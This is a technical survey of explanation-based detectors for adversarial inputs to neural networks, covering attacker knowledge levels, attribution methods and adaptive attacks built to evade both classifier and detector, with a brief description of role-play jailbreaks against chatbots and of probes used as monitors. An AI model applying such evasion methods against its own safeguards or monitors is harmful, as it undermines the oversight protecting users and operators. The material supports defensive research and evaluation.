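# Using Explanations of Deep Networks to Detect Adversarial Inputs When the Attacker Has Partial Knowledge

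## Adversarial inputs, detectors and what a gray-box attacker knows

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple numerical units. It learns a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a passage of text, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. A network that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still fail on an adversarial input, which is one deliberately built or altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers have produced adversarial inputs for image classifiers, speech recognisers, malware filters and chatbots.

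Some defences try to make the network answer correctly on adversarial inputs, by retraining it or by filtering the input first. Others add a detector, which accepts or rejects each input to the model. A detector doesn't have to recover the right answer, and Liu, Du and colleagues judged in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) that detection is usually easier to implement.

A detector can examine the raw input or evidence of how the network processed it. That evidence comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network arrives at its outputs. Vardhan, Liu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ExAD* that detectors generally perform well against attackers who do not know about the defence and rather poorly against attackers who know everything about it. A gray-box attacker is between these extremes and knows part of the defended system. Whether a detector that uses explanations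 can withstand such an attacker depends heavily on which part the attacker knows.

### Adversarial inputs

The usual definition starts from an ordinary input x and limits how far the attacker may move away from it. In the version that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) gave in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an altered input x′ is adversarial if the model misclassifies it and

D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

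where D measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small number, the attacker's budget. The assumption behind the bound is that a small enough change leaves the true class as it was, so that a new label must be a mistake. For images D is commonly one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel: with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.03, the attacker may touch every pixel but may move none of them by more than 3 per cent of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed.

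Sperl (2023), in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, adds a human judge H to the definition of an adversarial example to make the correct label explicit. The judge gives x and x′ the same label, and the network agrees with the judge on x but not on x′. Without the judge, a definition can count any change of label as a success, including one that corrects an earlier error. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

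For an image example, take a classifier of clothing pictures and a picture that belongs in some class other than "shirt". The attacker shifts the pixels slightly, a person sees no difference that matters, and the classifier now answers "shirt". A simple way to find a harmful shift is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y)).

Here y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓℓ has one entry per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This version aims for any wrong label. An attacker who wants a specific label, such as "shirt", lowers the loss for that label instead. Stronger attacks take many small steps instead of one large one.

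An example of an adversarial input for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Vassilev lists role playing as one technique in slides published by NIST, the US standards institute. The user asks the model to speak as a fictional character who has no rules to follow, then makes the forbidden request to that character.

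The distance bound does not carry over well to this case. A role-playing prompt need not resemble any innocent original, and the change need not be invisible, but the prompt must still obtain the content the attacker wants. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about malware, which may look quite different after alteration so long as it still does its damage. "Error" also means an output the developer has forbidden rather than a wrong label, and somebody has to decide which outputs count. Anyone claiming that a language model is robust therefore needs to specify separately what the attacker may do. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the attacker by knowledge, constraints such as a perturbation budget, and computing effort, which works for both images and text.

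### The model, the signal and the detector

Three letters are enough to describe every system of this kind. The model is f. The interpretability signal g(x) is a quantity meant to show how f reached its output on the input x. The detector d reads g(x), sometimes together with the output f(x), and returns "accept" or "reject". An attacker who faces the defended system has to find an x′ that meets two conditions:

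f(x′) is wrong or forbidden, and d accepts x′.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defined the task of an attacker who knows the detector as evading the original network f and the detector d simultaneously. The attack fails if the input sets off d or if f classifies it correctly. A high success rate against f alone is therefore little evidence that an attack would work on a defended system, and so is the ease of getting harmless inputs past d.

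Attribution is one source of the signal g. It gives each part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to the output: each pixel of an image, or each word of a prompt. The simplest attribution is again a gradient. Write f_c(x) for the score that the network gives to class c. Near a particular input x₀ the network behaves roughly like a straight-line function,

f_c(x) ≈ f_c(x₀) + w · (x − x₀), with w = ∇f_c(x₀),

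and the large entries of w mark the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. Laid out as a picture, the scores form an attribution map, which many authors call an explanation map or saliency map. A common variant multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its pixel. Liu and colleagues class all this as feature-level interpretation, because it relates input to output and does not look into the stages between.

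Activations are the numbers that a network computes inside its layers while it processes an input. In Sperl's notation layer i computes

h_i = σ(W_i h_{i−1} + b_i).

Layer i multiplies the activations of the layer before it by a table of learned weights W_i, adds learned constants b_i, and applies a simple function σ to each result. The most common σ, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Using activations in a detector takes almost no extra computation, since the network computes them anyway, while a gradient attribution requires another calculation that runs backwards through the layers. A single activation usually has no evident meaning to a person, but a detector does not necessarily need it to have one. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) fed the activations of a classifier's dense layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before, to a second network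 trained to flag adversarial inputs.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to recognise some property, such as harmful intent in a prompt. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations and compares it with a threshold. To train a probe, the builder collects inputs with and without the property, records their activations, and fits the probe's weights without changing f. A probe becomes a detector when the system uses its output to reject inputs, and a detector for a language model is also called a monitor. If a probe works well, the activations contain information about the property, but f may not use it, so an attacker may be able to change the probe's output without changing what f does.

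Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly rejects. Changing the threshold to catch more adversarial inputs generally means rejecting more ordinary ones too. A detector that rejects everything has a perfect true-positive rate, so neither figure means much alone. Vardhan and colleagues reported a detection rate above 98 per cent and a false-positive rate under 1.1 per cent against attackers unaware of their detector. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with exactly these rates would catch 980 of the 1,000 adversarial inputs in a million and wrongly reject about 11,000 ordinary ones, or about eleven false alarms for every real attack. This problem is easy to miss on benchmark sets with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial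 inputs.

The false-positive rate depends on the detector and on ordinary traffic, but the true-positive rate also depends on how the attacker made the adversarial inputs, and therefore on what the attacker knew. With the same threshold, a detector can have a true-positive rate of 98 per cent against one attacker and close to zero against another.

### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

In this field, an attacker's *knowledge* means what they can see, as distinct from what they can alter. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) divides it into training data, test data, the model's parameters and its outputs, and notes that research often treats each as either present or absent. In practice, an attacker may have a tenth of the training data or an older version of the weights. If the system has a detector, the list must also include the detector's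 design and parameters.

| Part of the system | What it consists of | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture of f | Number, type and size of the layers | Build a substitute model of the same shape |
| Weights of f | The numbers f learned in training | Compute exact gradients and attack f directly |
| Training data | The examples f or d learned from, or similar ones | Train substitutes for f or d |
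| Detector design | Which signal g it reads, what kind of classifier d is, how its builder trained it | Train a copy of d and aim the attack at both |
| Detector parameters | The learned numbers in d and its threshold | Compute how close an input is to rejection, and push it to the accepting side |
| Answers to queries | Labels, confidence scores, acceptances and rejections | Test candidate inputs and improve them by trial and error |

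The parts of an attacker's knowledge are partly independent. Many companies publish a model's weights but keep the training data private, and a service that hides everything else still has to return outputs to its users. An attacker can also use one part to make up for not having another. Without the weights of f, an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, build adversarial inputs on the substitute, and try them on f. An adversarial input transfers if it was built on one system and also succeeds against another. Transfer happens often enough that hiding the weights protects f less than it may seem to.

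Most authors describe an attacker's knowledge of the detector using three levels that Carlini and Wagner adopted from earlier work by Biggio and colleagues. An *unaware* attacker (their "zero-knowledge adversary") builds adversarial inputs against f and does not know a detector exists. A *partly informed* attacker ("limited-knowledge") knows the detection scheme and how the detector was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A *fully informed* attacker ("perfect-knowledge") also has the detector's parameters.

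These levels concern only the detector, so Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, list knowledge of the model separately. An attacker can know all of f and nothing of d. Definitions of the middle level also differ. Aldahdooh and colleagues assume that the partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and the features it reads, but not its architecture. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) assumes that the attacker lacks only the parameters, which it explains as not knowing the training set. An attacker who knows a detector's exact architecture can train a closer copy of it, so the same experiment could come out differently under the two definitions.

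Partly and fully informed attackers normally use adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. Knowledge of the defence makes an adaptive attack possible but does not ensure that it is a good one. A fully informed attacker who runs a standard attack with its default settings may do no better than an unaware one, so withstanding that attack is only weak evidence that a detector is robust.

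### What authors mean by "gray-box"

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box are older than this division, and authors use them to mean different things. White-box is the most consistent of the three. It generally means full knowledge, although some authors use it for full knowledge of the model but not the detector. Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box. The NIST (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats it as a range. The attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the model and its parameters but not the training data, or may have data distributed like the training data and know which features the system uses.

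Individual papers choose one point in that range, rarely the same one, and their assumptions about what the attacker knows of the model can be nearly opposite. Aldahdooh and colleagues assume that a gray-box attacker has the training data but not the architecture or weights, and so has to train a substitute model and rely on transfer. Sperl, whose work on dense-layer analysis takes gray-box attacks as its main threat model, assumes that the attacker has complete knowledge of the network, including its gradients, but does not know the defence. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) and *DAFAR* (2021) use the term as Sperl does.

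*MagNet* (2017) uses "gray-box" in yet another sense, for an attacker who knows the defence's structure, training set and training procedure but not its parameters. This attacker is far more dangerous to a detector than the one in Sperl's gray-box setting, who is unaware of the detector. Yet Carlini and Wagner call their own attack with this level of knowledge "black-box". Outside security experiments, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "grey-box access" to mean that an auditor can see some of a system's inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities.

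Other papers call Sperl's gray-box attacker "black-box". Vardhan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and all its parameters, but call the attack black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the detector. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) does the same. In this usage, a detector that stops nearly all black-box attacks was tested against an attacker who had every weight of the model, not one who could only send queries. This makes the result stronger than it sounds, but the attacker also made no attempt to avoid detection, which makes it weaker.

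*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that an attack success rate has meaning only under a defined threat model. From here on, a white-box attacker knows the whole defended system, f and d together, and a black-box attacker sees only its responses. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, specified in each case. "Unaware", "partly informed" and "fully informed" describe what the attacker knows about the detector alone. A partly informed attacker knows the detector's design but not its parameters. Under these definitions, the black-box experiments of Vardhan and colleagues are gray-box, because the attacker knows the model but is unaware of the detector.

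### Which secrets a defence may count on

Security engineers have long objected to all gray-box claims. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when its enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and conclude that nobody should assume the defence algorithm will remain secret. They see no justification for studying the unaware attacker, except as a minimum test that any detector should pass. They also report that Carlini and Wagner included this attacker in their paper only to show how badly some defences did, regretted not saying so, and discouraged others from citing the paper to support such tests.

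*DAFAR* argues, by contrast, that an attacker will have trouble learning everything about a model and its defences, because real products are confidential and come packaged. This is a fair description of many deployed systems, but it doesn't justify the much stronger assumption that experiments usually make, that the attacker doesn't suspect there is a detector. An attacker who doesn't know the details of a detector will still soon suspect that there is one if the system keeps rejecting their inputs.

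Kerckhoffs' principle allows some secrets. In cryptography, the key is secret while the algorithm is public. Carlini and colleagues similarly allow a defence to hide a small amount of information, provided that the defender can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for each input can meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, since an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

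Detector design does badly by these standards because a company cannot invent a new kind of detector every time somebody publishes or leaks the old one. Detector parameters do better on the first condition, because the defender can retrain the detector from a new random start with some effort. They may fail the second, since each acceptance or rejection reveals a little about where the threshold lies. A defence therefore most needs testing against the partly informed gray-box attacker, who knows the design but not the parameters. Tests against the unaware attacker show little, however well he knows f, because he is too weak.

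### Why explanations might help, and why they might not

Explanation-based detection rests on the idea that a network labels an adversarial input in an abnormal way. The clothing classifier learned the class "shirt" from pictures of shirts, and its attribution maps for those pictures highlight certain regions. A picture of something else, altered by many tiny changes so that the classifier labels it "shirt", lacks those regions. Vardhan and colleagues therefore expected its attribution map to look different from the normal maps for shirts, and they showed a pair of maps that clearly do. They added that people may not always see the difference, since a network may rely on features that mean nothing to them, but that a trained detector can still find it.

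Sperl and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial inputs provoke a distinctive pattern of activations in the dense layers regardless of the attack used, so a detector trained on known attacks would also catch unknown ones. An article in ERCIM News, *Detecting Adversarial Inputs by Looking in the Black Box*, describes a related method that tracks how activations change from layer to layer, using their distance from reference points for each class. The article leaves the study of attackers who know about the defence to later work.

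If the abnormality were a necessary part of being misclassified, no amount of knowledge would help the attacker, who could not remove it without also losing the wrong label. Nothing in the definition of an adversarial input guarantees this, however. The signal g(x′) is a function of x′, and the attacker chooses x′. A fully informed attacker can search for an input that lowers two quantities at once,

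A(x′) + λ · B(g(x′)),

where A is small when f gives the output the attacker wants, B is small when d accepts, and λ sets the balance between them. Vardhan and colleagues concede the point for any single attribution method. They cite findings that an attacker can manipulate an input until its map matches a map of his choosing, and this is their reason for combining several methods in one detector.

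Gradient attributions have a closer tie to attacks. Liu and colleagues showed that, for the standard cross-entropy loss,

∇ₓℓ = −(1/f_c) · ∇ₓf_c,

where f_c is the probability that the network gives to the correct class c. The right-hand side is the gradient attribution for that class with its sign reversed and its length rescaled. The vector that tells a defender which pixels matter most therefore also tells the attacker which way to push them. This does not make the attribution useless as a signal, since the detector reads it at x′ after the attack, where it may still look odd. It does mean that an attacker with the weights of f can compute the whole map himself, and if he knows that the detector reads this map, he can watch it change as he adjusts the input.

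A partly informed attacker can do all of this except evaluate B exactly, because B depends on the parameters of d. He has to train his own detector, lower B on that copy, and hope the attack transfers to the real one. Keeping the parameters secret therefore helps only to the extent that the attack works less well on the real detector than on the copy.

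## Detecting attacks from feature attributions

From 2019 onwards, several research groups built detectors that use feature attributions, and most reported catching nearly all the adversarial images they tried. The attackers in these experiments usually knew every weight of the classifier f but did not know that a detector existed. Three groups also tested attackers who knew about the detector. One detector still caught around nine in ten of these attackers' inputs, while another did little better than guessing.

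### Three ways to compute an attribution

The input gradient gives pixel i the slope of S_c, the score of the chosen class c:

φ(x)_i = ∂S_c(x)/∂x_i.

These slopes describe very small changes only. Where the network is so sure of its answer that its score has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even at pixels that matter a great deal. Integrated gradients, a common repair, takes a baseline image x̄, usually plain black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from x̄ to x:

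φ(x)_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα.

Leaving one feature out measures a larger change. Write x_(i) for the input with feature i replaced by a reference value such as 0. The attribution is the resulting fall in the probability of the chosen class:

φ(x)_i = f_c(x) − f_c(x_(i)).

This needs no gradients, but it needs one extra run of the network for each feature. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 features. Leaving out one feature at a time can also miss redundant evidence. Suppose that either of two pixels is enough by itself to make f output "shirt". Erasing only one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

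Shapley values deal with redundancy by removing features in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in S are present and reference values replace the rest. Then

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)).

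The last factor is what feature i adds to the group S, and the weights make the sum an average over all the orders in which the features could join. Each of the two redundant pixels adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so each gets ½. The scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the outputs for the full input and the baseline. The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms per feature, too many to compute for an image, so the usual implementation, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), approximates it.

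### ML-LOO: measuring how far the scores spread

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) computed leave-one-out attributions for photographs before and after an attack. The attacked copies looked the same as the originals, but their attribution scores were much more spread out. A detector can therefore reduce the attribution map to a single measure of spread and compare it with a threshold.

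They tried three measures of spread: the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the scores from their median), and the interquartile range (IQR), which is the gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles. A few extreme pixels hardly affect the IQR. All three measures worked, and they kept the IQR because it did slightly better.

An invented example shows the calculation for two eight-pixel images, A and B, both of which the classifier labels "shirt". Each row of probabilities gives the classifier's confidence in that label, first for the whole image and then with one pixel masked.

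| Masked pixel | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, probability | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Image A, attribution | | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Image B, probability | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Image B, attribution | | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

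For image A, the 25th percentile of the attributions is 0.01 and the 75th is 0.02, so the interquartile range (IQR) is 0.01. For image B, the percentiles are −0.10 and 0.20, so the IQR is 0.30. With an IQR threshold of 0.1, the detector accepts A and rejects B, although f gave both the same label. The standard deviation, about 0.01 for A and 0.17 for B, would also separate them.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that an attack tends to move an image into an unstable region of the classifier's decision surface, where changing almost any pixel can change the prediction. If so, the detector may also flag ordinary images that f finds ambiguous, and an attacker may be able to evade it by pushing the image further past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's attack allows this through a parameter c, the margin by which the score of the wrong class must exceed that of the right one. If a large c brings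 the probability of "shirt" to 0.999, masking one pixel will hardly change that probability, so the IQR will be tiny and the detector will accept the image. Yang and colleagues found that their IQR detector had this weakness, as did several older detectors.

Their answer was to extend the method to inner layers, which gives the method its name (ML stands for multi-layer). An adversarial image starts out almost identical to its original and ends up in a different class, so its representation has to drift away from the original's somewhere along the network. They expected neurons in the middle layers to show uncertainty that the final output no longer shows. For a neuron n with activation f_n(x), the attribution is

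φ_n(x)_i = f_n(x) − f_n(x_(i)).

This costs no further runs of the network, because the runs that produced the masked outputs also computed the inner activations. Neurons differ in scale, so the detector fits a weight to each. It rejects x if

b + Σ_n w_n · IQR(φ_n(x)) > t.

Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two groups, fits b and the weights w_n to 1,000 adversarial images and their 1,000 originals. The threshold t depends on how many false positives the user will accept.

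Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Two of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and its many-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), change each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε. The other four search for a small change that is just enough to alter the predicted label. These are Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, JSMA (which alters only a few pixels) and the Boundary attack (which needs only the labels that f returns). None of the six attacks took the detector into account.

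With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, ML-LOO caught 86 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner images at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and 98 per cent at 5 per cent. With a DenseNet classifier on CIFAR-100, it caught 7, 66 and 88 per cent at false-positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Many papers report only the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC in the CIFAR-100 case was high, at 0.958, even though the detector missed 93 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

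The detector's performance also depended on which adversarial images it was trained on. After training on Carlini–Wagner images of mixed confidence, it caught 59 per cent of new ones at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, while three older detectors caught between 19 and 28 per cent. On low-confidence images, it caught only 34 per cent. After training on Carlini–Wagner images alone, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, it caught 96 per cent of DeepFool images and 97 per cent of Boundary images, but 48 per cent of PGD and 14 per cent of FGSM images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method carries over to unknown attacks. This seems true for attacks that, like Carlini–Wagner, look for a small change that is enough to fool the classifier, and much less true for attacks that use a fixed perturbation budget. An attacker who doesn't know about ML-LOO can still choose a different attack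 or confidence setting.

### Changing the explanation, the detector or the training data

ML-LOO summarises each attribution map by its spread and ignores where the high scores are. Most other detectors pass the whole map to a second network. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) does this too, but applies SHAP to the neurons of the penultimate layer instead of the pixels, because those neurons represent high-level features. This produces a table, called a signature, whose entry in row i and column j is the contribution of neuron i to class j. A neural network then learns to distinguish the signatures of ordinary images from those of adversarial ones.

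They hypothesize that an attack can alter only the non-robust features of an image, leaving robust ones, such as the wheels of a car, intact. Non-robust features are faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small change can overturn. In their illustration, the signatures of car images share five conspicuous rows. After an attack made f classify one of the cars as a cat, two of the five rows remained, along with part of a pattern typical of cats. They call this interpretation speculative. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 against attacks on the classifier that included FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

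ExAD, the detector of Vardhan and colleagues, uses five explanation methods together. They also considered a sixth, the plain input gradient, but dropped it because it performed unacceptably on their validation data. Two of the five are integrated gradients and gradient-times-input. The other three, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, pass the output score back through the layers by special rules. ExAD has a separate small detector for each pairing of the ten classes with the five methods, fifty in all. When f labels an image "shirt", the five "shirt" detectors each check the map from their own method, and ExAD rejects the image if any of them flags its map as abnormal.

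This rule makes it hard for an attack to go undetected, but it also combines the detectors' false alarms. Vardhan and colleagues therefore limited each autoencoder-based detector to at most 0.2 per cent false positives on validation data, and the combined rate on new images was 0.62 to 0.85 per cent. A second version, which learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, had rates of 0.90 to 1.08 per cent. Both versions of ExAD had high detection rates against unaware attackers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. However, two of the six attacks had a budget of ε = 0.3 on every dataset, and bigger changes are generally easier to detect. Yang and colleagues used 0.03, apparently on the same scale, for their high-confidence PGD attack on CIFAR-10.

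At about the same time, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed X-Ensemble in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*. Four of its networks each take one kind of attribution map as input, and a fifth takes the raw image. Each network classifies its input as clean, attacked under an ℓ2 limit, or attacked under an ℓ∞ limit. A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, combines the five outputs. Wang and colleagues chose a forest partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to use. When the detector rejects an image, a further component adds random noise to some of the pixels with the highest attributions and classifies the image again.

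The "grey-box" attacker of Wang and colleagues knows the structure and parameters of f but is unaware of any defence. Against this attacker, X-Ensemble had AUCs between 0.98 and 1.00 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their "black-box" attacker is also unaware of any defence, and has to build the adversarial images on a substitute classifier. Although this attacker is weaker, the AUC for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector having been trained on images built against f itself. They add that far fewer of the substitute-built images fool f, and they computed these AUCs only for images that did.

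All the detectors so far, apart from one version of ExAD, need adversarial examples for training. Ko and Lim (2021) trained a detector without them in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*. For each class, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it only on input-gradient maps of ordinary images, so it learned to rebuild those well. A map that it rebuilds badly is probably unlike the maps of ordinary images, so the detector rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold for that class. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. Their attacker had the model's parameters and the training and test images, and used standard attacks on f.

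Ko and Lim argue that detectors trained on known attacks, such as the one that uses SHAP signatures, do worse on unknown ones. Fidel and colleagues report that the same detector generalises well, which probably depends on how varied the training attacks are. ExAD's results fit this view. When its supervised version was trained on only one kind of Carlini–Wagner attack, detection of some other attacks fell to between 86 and 92 per cent. It is less clear why the input gradient worked well for Ko and Lim but failed in ExAD. Ko and Lim tested only on handwritten digits, whose gradient maps may be unusually regular.

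In *Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, Su, Yang and colleagues detect attacks without a trained detector. They compute attribution maps for the image and a smoothed copy, then measure the entropy of each map, which is high when its values are varied and hard to predict. The method accepts the image if smoothing lowers the entropy and rejects it otherwise. On MNIST, it caught over 99 per cent of the inputs from two Carlini–Wagner attacks, and 80 per cent from a third Carlini–Wagner attack and from two many-step gradient attacks. They give no figure for false positives. They describe the attacks as white-box, although all of them target only the classifier.

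The detector of Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, starts a new attack on each image it receives. It takes a single FGSM step towards a class a, turning the image I into I_a, and records how the activations of layer m respond:

Δf_m(I, a) = f_m(I_a) − f_m(I).

The step follows the loss gradient, so it is in effect a rescaled gradient attribution. The detector repeats the step on a copy of the image with up to three pixels randomly altered, and on the most similar ordinary image from the predicted class. It then measures the angles between the three responses. For an ordinary image, the responses point in similar directions. An adversarial image lies in the wrong neighbourhood, so its response tends to differ from that of its supposed neighbour and to change direction after a slight random alteration. Wu and colleagues do this for the four most probable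 classes and classify all the angles with a random forest. The average AUC over five attacks was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet, a set of full-sized photographs in a thousand classes.

The results against unaware attackers, who knew f but not the detector, compare as follows.

| Detector | Datasets | Attacks | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO, Yang and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner (one of six) | 66–98% | 5% |
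| SHAP signatures, Fidel and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and others | AUC about 0.97 | – |
| ExAD, Vardhan and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Two many-step gradient attacks, JSMA, three Carlini–Wagner | 98–100% | 0.6–1.1% |
| X-Ensemble, Wang and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, DDN (another ℓ2 attack) | AUC 0.98–1.00 | – |
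| Gradient-map autoencoders, Ko and Lim | MNIST | FGSM, PGD, a variant of FGSM with momentum | AUC 0.958–0.994 | – |
| Entropy after smoothing, Su and colleagues | MNIST | Two many-step gradient attacks, three Carlini–Wagner | 80–99.9% | No figure |
| Gradient directions, Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Boundary, ADef (which bends the image) | Mean AUC 0.979 and 0.986 | – |

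A dash means that the result is an AUC, which covers all thresholds. The rows are not directly comparable because the classifiers, budgets and attacks all differ. The scores are also several years old, and most come from small images and modestly sized classifiers.

### Results against attackers who knew the detector

Vardhan and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of ExAD. The attack begins with an image x′ that already fools f and that ExAD would reject. The attacker picks an ordinary image of the target class whose map the detector accepts, calls that map h*, and looks for a nearby image x″ that minimises

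‖h_j(x″) − h*‖² + γ · ‖f(x″) − f(x′)‖².

The first term makes the map of explanation method j resemble h*, and the second keeps the wrong label in place.

The attack worked against the method it targeted. When that was gradient-times-input, the detectors using its maps caught only 19 per cent of the images. The attack also transferred to related methods. The guided-backpropagation detectors caught only 18 per cent of the images built to mislead LRP. It transferred poorly between the gradient methods and the others, so at least one of the five detectors usually flagged the image. ExAD as a whole still caught between 88.6 and 99.7 per cent of the images, depending on the target, with the false-positive rate still at about 1 per cent.

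These figures are the best that any attribution detector discussed here achieved against an informed attacker, but the attack left much of the attacker's knowledge unused. It targeted only one of the five methods and tried to copy one particular map. Any map the detector accepts would do, and an attacker with the detector's parameters could aim for acceptance directly. Vardhan and colleagues also tried and failed to mislead all five methods together. The part of the objective that measures the maps hardly fell during the search, each method needed different settings, and the graphics card often ran out of memory. They conclude that such an attack is considerably difficult and leave a better one to future work. A determined attacker with more computing power might overcome some of these obstacles.

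Wang and colleagues assumed that a random forest could not be attacked directly, so they attacked one of X-Ensemble's networks at a time and relied on the images transferring to the whole detector. Between 26 and 45 per cent of the images evaded the detector, and only about 10 per cent of those also fooled f. If both figures apply to the same images, roughly 3 to 5 per cent of attempts succeeded against the defended system. The 10 per cent figure is so low that the attack probably gave little weight to fooling f, and an attacker who pursued both goals together would presumably do better. The forest's lack of a gradient also gives little lasting protection, because anyone who knows the design can train an ordinary network to imitate the forest and use that network's gradient.

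Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their attacker used PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images to raise the loss of f and all the detector's angle similarities at the same time. The AUC, which had averaged 0.986 on this dataset, fell to between 0.625 and 0.641. The attack fooled f on 54 to 60 per cent of the images, so having to evade the detector did hinder the attacker. With one class instead of four, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.61, and fooling f was easier. The informed attacker also had a larger perturbation budget, a tenth of the pixel range instead of about a sixteenth, which may explain part of the drop.

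ExAD and X-Ensemble did well when the attacker targeted one component at a time, while Wu and colleagues' detector did badly when the attacker targeted all components at once. This is consistent with the strength of the attack deciding the outcome, but the three tests differ in too many other ways to prove it.

There appears to be no published test of this kind for ML-LOO, in the original paper or later. Yang and colleagues criticised an earlier detector because an attacker could fool its extra neural network and the classifier at the same time. ML-LOO replaces that network with a weighted sum of spreads, but an attacker who knows the weights can work out how to lower the sum. Neither Ko and Lim nor Su and colleagues tested an informed attacker. No later attack on ExAD, X-Ensemble or the gradient-direction detector seems to have settled whether the original tests were strong enough. The original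 tests of these three detectors also gave the attacker the detector itself, so they do not measure how well the detectors withstand someone who knows only the design.

### What attributions add to features of the image

A detector may not need to look inside f at all. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers from the image alone. Nine describe how the image's detail divides between coarse and fine patterns, 39 describe how sharply and in which directions brightness changes from pixel to pixel, two measure edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a reference set of ordinary images. A small classifier with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters then decides whether the image is adversarial. The features are interpretable because each has a plain meaning, but they explain nothing about f, which the detector never uses.

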